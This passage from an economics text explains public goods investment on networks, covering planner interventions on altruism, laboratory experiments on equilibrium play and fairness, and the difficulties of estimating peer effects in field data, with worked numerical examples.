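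U_i = g_i(x_i + S_i) − c_i x_i + Σ_j a_ij g_j(x_j + S_j),

where the sum covers i's neighbours and a_ij is how much i cares about j's benefit. Person i now invests when their own extra benefit, plus the neighbours' extra benefits weighted by a_ij, covers the cost. Suppose a mask costs its wearer 1 in discomfort and gives them a benefit of 0.4 and each of three neighbours a benefit of 0.3. The person wears it if 0.4 + 0.9a is at least 1, so they must value a neighbour's benefit at two thirds of their own or more.

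The planner chooses who should invest and looks for the cheapest campaigns that make those choices an equilibrium. With these choices fixed, the extra benefits are known numbers, so each person's equilibrium condition is a linear inequality in the a_ij. If the planner can run each campaign at any strength, linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds the cheapest plan.

If each campaign is all or nothing, the problem is NP-complete, even when every campaign affects only one relationship. It is easier if Asha can come to care more about Ravi without him caring more about her, because each relationship then affects only one person's choice. For each person, the planner needs the cheapest set of relationships that covers the gap between cost and benefit. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by weight and value. Fast methods can get as close to the lowest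 cost as the planner likes.

If caring is always mutual, a change that persuades one person to invest may also persuade another who was supposed to stay out. In this case, the planner can solve the problem quickly if each investing neighbour adds the same fixed benefit for everyone. The model assumes that the planner knows how much each campaign changes people's concern for others, and that people will follow the planner's suggestion when there are several equilibria.

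## Do people invest as the models predict?

In a laboratory, researchers choose the network and the payoffs, so they know what the theory predicts before anyone invests. In the field, they see only who is linked to whom and what people did, so they have to estimate the interaction strength from those data.

Two kinds of laboratory game test different claims. When the target is positive, even a selfish person would invest if nobody else did, and the theory predicts who invests and who free-rides. In linear games, a unit always costs the contributor more than it returns to them, so the target is zero and selfish people contribute nothing on any network. Linear games can therefore test whether people are selfish, but not which of several equilibria a group will reach.

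### Four people with a positive target

*Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011) reports the first experiment on Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 model. At Utrecht University, 300 participants, mostly students, played in groups of four on six networks. These were the star, the line, the circle, the network in which everyone is linked, a triangle with a fourth person attached to one corner, and a circle with one diagonal link.

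Participants could invest any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Their payoff in points was

72.13 ln(1 + y_i) − 36.07x_i,

where y_i is their own investment plus their neighbours'. This is the logarithmic benefit from earlier sections on a larger scale, with a target of 1 and δ = 1. Each group played 20 rounds in the same positions and saw everyone's investments and payoffs after each round. The analysis leaves out the first five rounds.

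Groups were exactly at an equilibrium in only 2.4% of rounds, or 5.4% counting investments within 0.1 of one. That is still far more than chance would give, since four people with 101 options each can produce about 104 million combinations.

When groups reached an equilibrium, it was mostly one that is stable in theory. On the star, the centre never provided the good alone. In every equilibrium on the circle, two opposite people invested, rather than everyone sharing equally. Groups stayed at an exact equilibrium for three or more rounds in only five cases. In all five, each free-rider had at least two investing neighbours, which is the stability condition for δ = 1.

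Average investments don't show how individual groups behaved. On the circle, the average was 0.36, close to the 0.33 of equal sharing, although no group ever shared equally. On the star, the centre invested 0.34 on average and each outer person 0.56. The centre invested less, as predicted, but in the stable equilibrium it invests 0 and each outer person invests 1. Across all the networks, people with more neighbours invested less, and attitude to risk had no detectable effect.

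Average payoffs were about 34 points on the star and the line, 37 on the circle and the triangle with a fourth person, 40 on the circle with a diagonal, and 41 when everyone was linked. Payoffs therefore tended to rise with more links, as the theory predicts for this benefit function. But they averaged 12% below those of the best equilibrium, and by the last five rounds many of the differences between networks had disappeared. The published version, *Network structure and strategic investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2012), also reports that coordination often failed and that, when play settled, it moved almost only towards the predicted equilibria.

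### Letting people adjust

In *Social preferences on networks* (Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2024), 120 students played the same model with a target of 12 and investments in whole numbers. Their payoff was

y_i(29 − y_i) − 5x_i

for y_i up to 14, with a benefit that rose more slowly above that. A round lasted between 30 and 90 seconds. Participants could change their investment at any moment while watching everyone else's, and only the investments at the unannounced end counted. After each round they moved to a new group and position. The researchers used the same six networks and added a linked pair.

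The table gives the share of rounds that ended exactly at an equilibrium for selfish players:

| Network | Rosenkranz and Weitzel | Rezaei and colleagues | Who invested in these equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Linked pair** | not tested | 41% | Usually both, 6 units each |
| **Everyone linked** | 5.4% | 22% | Nearly always unequal shares |
| **Star** | 4.7% | 16% | Always the outer people |
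| **Triangle with a fourth person** | 1.3% | 18% | Nearly always the people other than the best-connected one |
| **Circle with a diagonal** | 2.3% | 8% | Usually the two people with fewer links |
| **Line** | 0.5% | 11% | Varied |
| **Circle** | 0.4% | 11% | Usually two opposite people |

Equilibrium play was several times more common in the second experiment. The chance to watch others and respond probably explains much of this, but the experiments also differed in how finely people could vary their investment and in whether groups stayed together, so we can't attribute the whole difference to continuous adjustment.

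Even with this help, most rounds did not end in an exact equilibrium, but many ended close to one. On the star network, a third of rounds ended with everyone's investment within two units of the equilibrium in which the outer people invest.

### Fairness as a way to choose

About four in five of the linked pairs that reached an equilibrium split the 12 units equally, which the selfish model doesn't explain. In that model, any split between the two people is an equilibrium, and the stability tests don't favour one split over another.

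Rezaei and colleagues explain this with social preferences, meaning that people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. If π_i is person i's payoff and k_i their number of neighbours, their utility is

U_i = π_i + (σ_i/k_i) Σ_ahead (π_j − π_i) + (ρ_i/k_i) Σ_behind (π_j − π_i).

The first sum covers neighbours who earn more than i, and the second covers those who earn less. A negative σ_i represents envy of neighbours who earn more, and a positive ρ_i represents guilt towards those who earn less. Someone with both is averse to inequality. Someone with negative values of both is spiteful, and would give up some of their own payoff to lower a neighbour's.

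Even weak preferences of this kind can remove equilibria. Suppose the centre of a star provides all 12 units and is slightly envious of the three outer people, who invest nothing. The centre's best investment is then a little below 12. An earlier section showed that even a small cut by the centre leads to further cuts, until only the outer people invest. If two linked people dislike inequality, any unequal split makes one envious and the other guilty, so only the equal split remains an equilibrium.

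The same preferences don't help on the circle. If two opposite people invest slightly less than 12 each out of envy, both free-riders still receive nearly 24 and have no reason to invest. The star differs because its centre has access to everything its neighbours can use, which is true of nobody on the circle.

Rezaei and colleagues estimated each participant's σ and ρ from their choices in the experiment. About 29% were averse to inequality, 23% were spiteful and only 4% cared solely about their own payoff. The researchers then compared groups whose members' preferences suited their positions with other groups. Among groups with at most moderate social preferences, suitable pairs were at an exact equal split in 40% of the moments that could count for payment, against 23% for other pairs. On the star, suitable groups spent 16% of those moments at the equilibrium where the outer people invest,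 against 7% for other groups. Suitable groups also settled sooner.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers inferred people's preferences from the same rounds they then tried to explain. They argue that errors in measuring preferences would make the true effect look smaller, and their simulations support this for random errors. But when a pair splits equally, its members also look averse to inequality, which would make the effect look larger. Measuring preferences separately would resolve this, but the researchers worried that it would tire participants in an experiment that already took 80 minutes.

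In groups of four where everyone was linked, the theory predicted equal sharing if the members had the right preferences. Few groups had those preferences, and none of the groups that did shared equally.

Concern for fairness also didn't make the outcomes more equal. Total investment stayed close to the prediction for selfish players, and on the star network the player at the centre usually ended up better off than the others. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that social preferences help people agree on an equilibrium but reinforce the inequality the network creates.

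### Yes-or-no choices

Coordination is much easier when people can only invest or not invest. In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) began with 240 students in Innsbruck, who played 40 rounds in groups of five that changed every round. They used three networks: a line from A to E; the same line with an added link between B and D, which creates a triangle of B, C and D; and the second network without the link between C and D.

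The substitutes version was the best-shot game, with a benefit of 100 points and a cost of 50. In the complements version, a person who stayed out got 50 points, and one who invested got 33.33 for each neighbour who also invested. Investing therefore earned more than staying out only if at least two neighbours also invested.

When investments are substitutes, each network has some equilibria with two investors and others with three. The group earns more in total with two investors (400 instead of 350), because fewer people pay and everyone still either invests or has a neighbor who does. But participants settled on the equilibrium in which A, C and E invest. Individual choices matched it 88% of the time, and whole groups played it exactly in 37% of the first 20 rounds and 68% of the last 20.

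Charness and colleagues explain the choice by what happens when an investor mistakenly fails to invest. If A, C or E does so, in nearly every case only that person loses out and wants to change. If there are only two investors and one fails to invest, at least two people are left without the good and want to invest, so the group may not return to its earlier pattern of investment. In two of the three networks, each free-rider also has two investing neighbours, as the stability condition for δ = 1 requires.

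When investments are complements, the line and the third network each have only one equilibrium, in which nobody invests, and 96% of choices matched it. The network with a triangle has a second equilibrium, in which B, C and D invest and get 66.67 each. Participants in those three positions invested 74% of the time, although one of the four sets of ten participants abandoned that equilibrium almost entirely.

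#### Not knowing the network

In other sessions, participants knew how many neighbours they had and how likely each network was, but not which network they were in. Galeotti and colleagues had predicted that this limited information would leave fewer equilibria, in which people decide by their number of neighbours. With substitutes, choices fit the theory well. When the triangle network had a probability of 0.2, the theory predicted that only people with one neighbour would invest. At 0.8, it predicted that people with two neighbours would invest as well. Choices matched the first prediction 88% of the time and the second 84% of the time.

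With complements, uncertainty about the network made cooperation much harder. When the triangle network had a probability of 0.8, the equilibrium in which people with two or three neighbours invest still existed, but in the last ten rounds only 4% of people with two neighbours and 15% of those with three invested. When Charness and colleagues raised the probability to 0.95, people with several neighbours at first invested about as often as under certainty. Their investment then declined over the 40 rounds, while under certainty it held steady.

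More links made the good equilibrium easier to reach. In a later experiment, 180 people played the complements game on networks of 20, again knowing their number of neighbours but not their position. On the sparsest network, play moved towards nobody investing. On two others with seven more links, about 90% of people with two neighbours invested and nearly everyone with three or four did. All three networks had the same two equilibria, so the theory alone did not predict this difference. An extra link makes the good equilibrium more profitable for the two people it connects, and this seems to be enough to make people try to reach that equilibrium.

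### When the selfish choice is zero

Suppose each point a person contributes returns 0.4 points to them and 0.4 to each of five neighbours. A person who contributes a point loses 0.6 points, whatever the neighbours do, but the group receives 2.4 in total. Selfish people keep all their points, although everyone would be better off if all contributed.

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a game of this kind online on five networks, which ranged from separate cliques to a random network. They found no significant effect of the network on average contributions. One might have expected cooperation to survive best in cliques, because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, and cooperators in a clique can reinforce each other.

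They then planted artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. Real participants responded like conditional cooperators, but they were as likely to cut their contributions next to a player who gave nothing as to raise them next to one who gave everything. The benefits of a generous player reached only direct neighbours. Cliques can thus reinforce low contributions as easily as high ones.

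Links can affect contributions in such games by carrying information. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2010), in which four people shared one public good and the network determined only whose past contributions each person saw. Contributions were 30–40% higher on the star and the fully linked network, which both have someone who sees everyone and is seen by everyone, than on the line and the circle.

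Conditional cooperators tend to match neighbours who invest more, which works against the free-riding in the first kind of game. A mixture of free-riding and conditional cooperation could explain why the centre of the star invested 0.34 instead of nothing in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's experiment, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from simple mistakes.

### Limited reasoning and repetition

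Many people did not choose the best reply. In Rosenkranz and Weitzel's experiment, only 16% of decisions were exact best replies to what the neighbours had invested in the previous round, and 27% were within 0.1 of the best reply. Some of the others may have been sensible responses to what people expected their neighbours to do next, but this seems unlikely for most of them. Difficulty agreeing on an equilibrium therefore explains only part of the failure to reach one.

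People may also consider only those close to them in the network. Rosenkranz and Weitzel cite a 2009 experiment by Ballester and colleagues in which participants, playing a game with a single equilibrium, took into account only people up to two links away. This matters more when δ is larger, because a walk of three steps has a weight of δ³, which is 0.027 at δ = 0.3 and 0.73 at δ = 0.9. Ignoring distant people is a small mistake at δ = 0.3 but can be a large one at δ = 0.9.

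Repetition matters because people who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other. When everyone was linked, Rosenkranz and Weitzel's groups averaged more than 50 points each in the first round, which was possible only by investing more than the selfish amount. Every equilibrium of the one-shot game gives an average of 41. By the last round they averaged less than 35. In the last five rounds, investment fell among people with two or three neighbours but not among those with one, who had no other neighbour to rely on. Groups that played for 40 rounds colluded on high investments more often than those that played for 20.

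Repetition can explain some investment above the selfish prediction, and the approach of the last round can explain why the extra investment faded. Repetition explains less in the experiments of Rezaei and colleagues and of Charness and colleagues, where groups changed every round and people came closer to the predicted equilibria.

In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the network. *Endogenous network formation in local public goods* (Chen, Lane and McDonald, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which players choose their links. Choosing links well is itself difficult. Rosenkranz and Weitzel cite an experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2009) on link formation alone, in which identical players failed completely to form the predicted networks, but players who differed from one another moved towards an efficient network over time.

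### Estimating δ outside the laboratory

Researchers in the field usually have a survey that records each person's friends or neighbours, investment, and characteristics such as age or farm size. They assume the target depends on these characteristics and look for the value of δ at which the best replies fit the data.

Checking whether people with high-investing neighbours invest less or more themselves fails to test the models, because influence runs both ways. If Asha's investment affects Ravi's and Ravi's affects Asha's, a simple comparison can't separate the two effects.

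#### The reflection problem

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a deeper difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. A person and their mirror image always move together, and someone who saw only this could not tell whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them.

Suppose pupils study 1 hour, plus 1 more if their parents went to university, plus half of their class's average hours. If u_i is 1 for pupils with such parents and 0 for others, and ū is the share of such pupils in the class, then the class average is 2 + 2ū, and each pupil studies

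x_i = 1 + u_i + 0.5(2 + 2ū) = 2 + u_i + ū.

The same formula can arise if pupils don't influence each other's study at all, but educated parents help the whole class, for example by running a homework club. Each pupil then studies 2 hours, plus 1 if their own parents went to university, plus ū. No amount of data on such classes can therefore show which explanation is true.

The difference matters for policy. If a school pays one pupil to study an extra hour, total study in the class rises by 2 hours under the first explanation, because the others respond, and by only 1 hour under the second.

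#### Friends of friends

Networks help because people have different friends. Suppose Ravi is a neighbour of both Asha and Meera, who don't know each other. All three have a target of 1, and δ is 0.4. A discount on seed raises Meera's target by 0.17. At the new equilibrium, Meera invests 0.21 more, Ravi 0.10 less and Asha 0.04 more.

The discount can affect Asha's investment only through Ravi's, so the ratio of her change to his, −0.04/0.10, gives a δ of 0.4. Comparing Ravi with Meera would give −0.10/0.21, or a δ of about 0.48, which is too high because Ravi is also responding to Asha, and Meera to Ravi.

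In 2009, Yann Bramoullé, Habiba Djebbari and Bernard Fortin showed that, in the standard model with averages, peer effects can be recovered whenever some people have friends of friends who aren't their own friends. The classroom example has no such people, because everyone is in everyone else's reference group.

The method depends on knowing the links. If Asha and Meera were neighbours but the survey missed the link, the discount would lead both Asha and Ravi to cut back by 0.06. Dividing one change by the other would give +1, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that investments were strong complements.

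It also requires that nothing else connects Asha to Meera's discount. People tend to choose friends who are like themselves, and neighbours share weather and soil. If the farmers who qualify for discounts live in villages where everyone is keen on new seed, Asha may test more for that reason alone. Giving the discount to randomly chosen farmers removes this problem, even if Asha's friendships aren't random.

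### Zeros and multiple equilibria

Estimates of peer effects can also go wrong when they ignore the fact that investment cannot fall below zero. Suppose a farmer has a target of 1 and δ = 0.5. If her neighbours invest 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in total, she invests 1, 0.5, 0, 0 or 0. The best-fitting straight line through these five points has a slope of −0.25, so the estimated δ is half the true one. The estimate is too low because she already invests nothing when her neighbours invest 2, so she cannot cut her investment further when they invest more.

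Researchers can correct for this by treating a zero as "at most zero", a standard technique. Multiple equilibria are harder to handle. Bramoullé and colleagues show that common methods can misestimate peer effects because they assume that each set of targets leads to only one outcome.

When four farmers live in a line, with targets of 1 and δ = 0.8, the two stable equilibria are 1, 0, 0.56, 0.56 and its mirror image, as an earlier section showed. Across many such villages, if each equilibrium occurs in half of them, the farmers at the ends invest 0.78 on average and those in the middle 0.28. The matrix formula for active people fits these averages exactly, but with δ = 0.64 and a target of 0.96. A researcher who fitted the formula to the averages would see no sign of a problem and would underestimate how strongly the farmers respond to each other.

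Looking at one village at a time doesn't solve this. In the village with investments of 1, 0, 0.56 and 0.56, the formula gives the second farmer a target of 1.24, even at the correct δ, so the farmer who tests nothing would seem to want the information most.

Estimation methods usually compare how likely the observed investments are under different values of δ. With two equilibria, that likelihood depends on how often groups reach each one, which the model doesn't predict, so a researcher has to assume these frequencies or estimate them too. In the laboratory, groups that settled mostly did so at stable equilibria. This gives researchers some guidance, but little when several equilibria are stable, as in these villages.

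The problem can't arise if |λmin(G)| is below 1/δ, because the model then has only one equilibrium, and correcting for zeros is enough. Bramoullé and colleagues recommend measuring the lowest eigenvalue alongside the usual statistics on a network. A researcher should still be wary if the estimated δ is close to 1/|λmin(G)|, because the example shows that ignoring multiple equilibria can make δ look smaller than it is.

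### Peer effects that aren't linear

Most estimates assume that people respond to the average of their friends' behaviour, and that each friend counts equally. Boucher and colleagues tested this assumption on data about American teenagers in their 2024 paper. They replaced the average with

((1/k) Σ_j x_j^p)^{1/p},

where the sum covers a person's k friends and the data determine p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p rises, the friends who do most count for more, and for a very large p only the most active friend matters. For a very negative p, only the least active one does.

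Suppose a student has two friends, who study 1 and 3 hours. The norm is 2 hours at p = 1, about 2.24 at p = 2, and close to 3 when p is very large. If a tutoring programme gets the weaker friend to study 2 hours instead of 1, the norm at p = 1 rises by half an hour. When p is very large, the norm stays at 3, so the programme has no effect on the student, but getting the stronger friend to study more would raise the norm by the full increase in that friend's hours.

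Boucher and colleagues found that for many of the activities they studied, teenagers did not follow the simple average of their peers' behavior. Policy simulations that assumed they did led to the wrong conclusions. Root and Sadler cite this as evidence that linear estimates can cause significant policy errors.

If only a student's most active friend matters, small changes in what the other friends do have no effect on the student, and a planner who calculated centralities from the whole friendship network would be using the wrong network. The links that count would also change whenever a different friend became the most active. The eigenvalue conditions and the centrality formula assume that each link has a fixed strength, so under such a norm they can at best describe small changes around one equilibrium.
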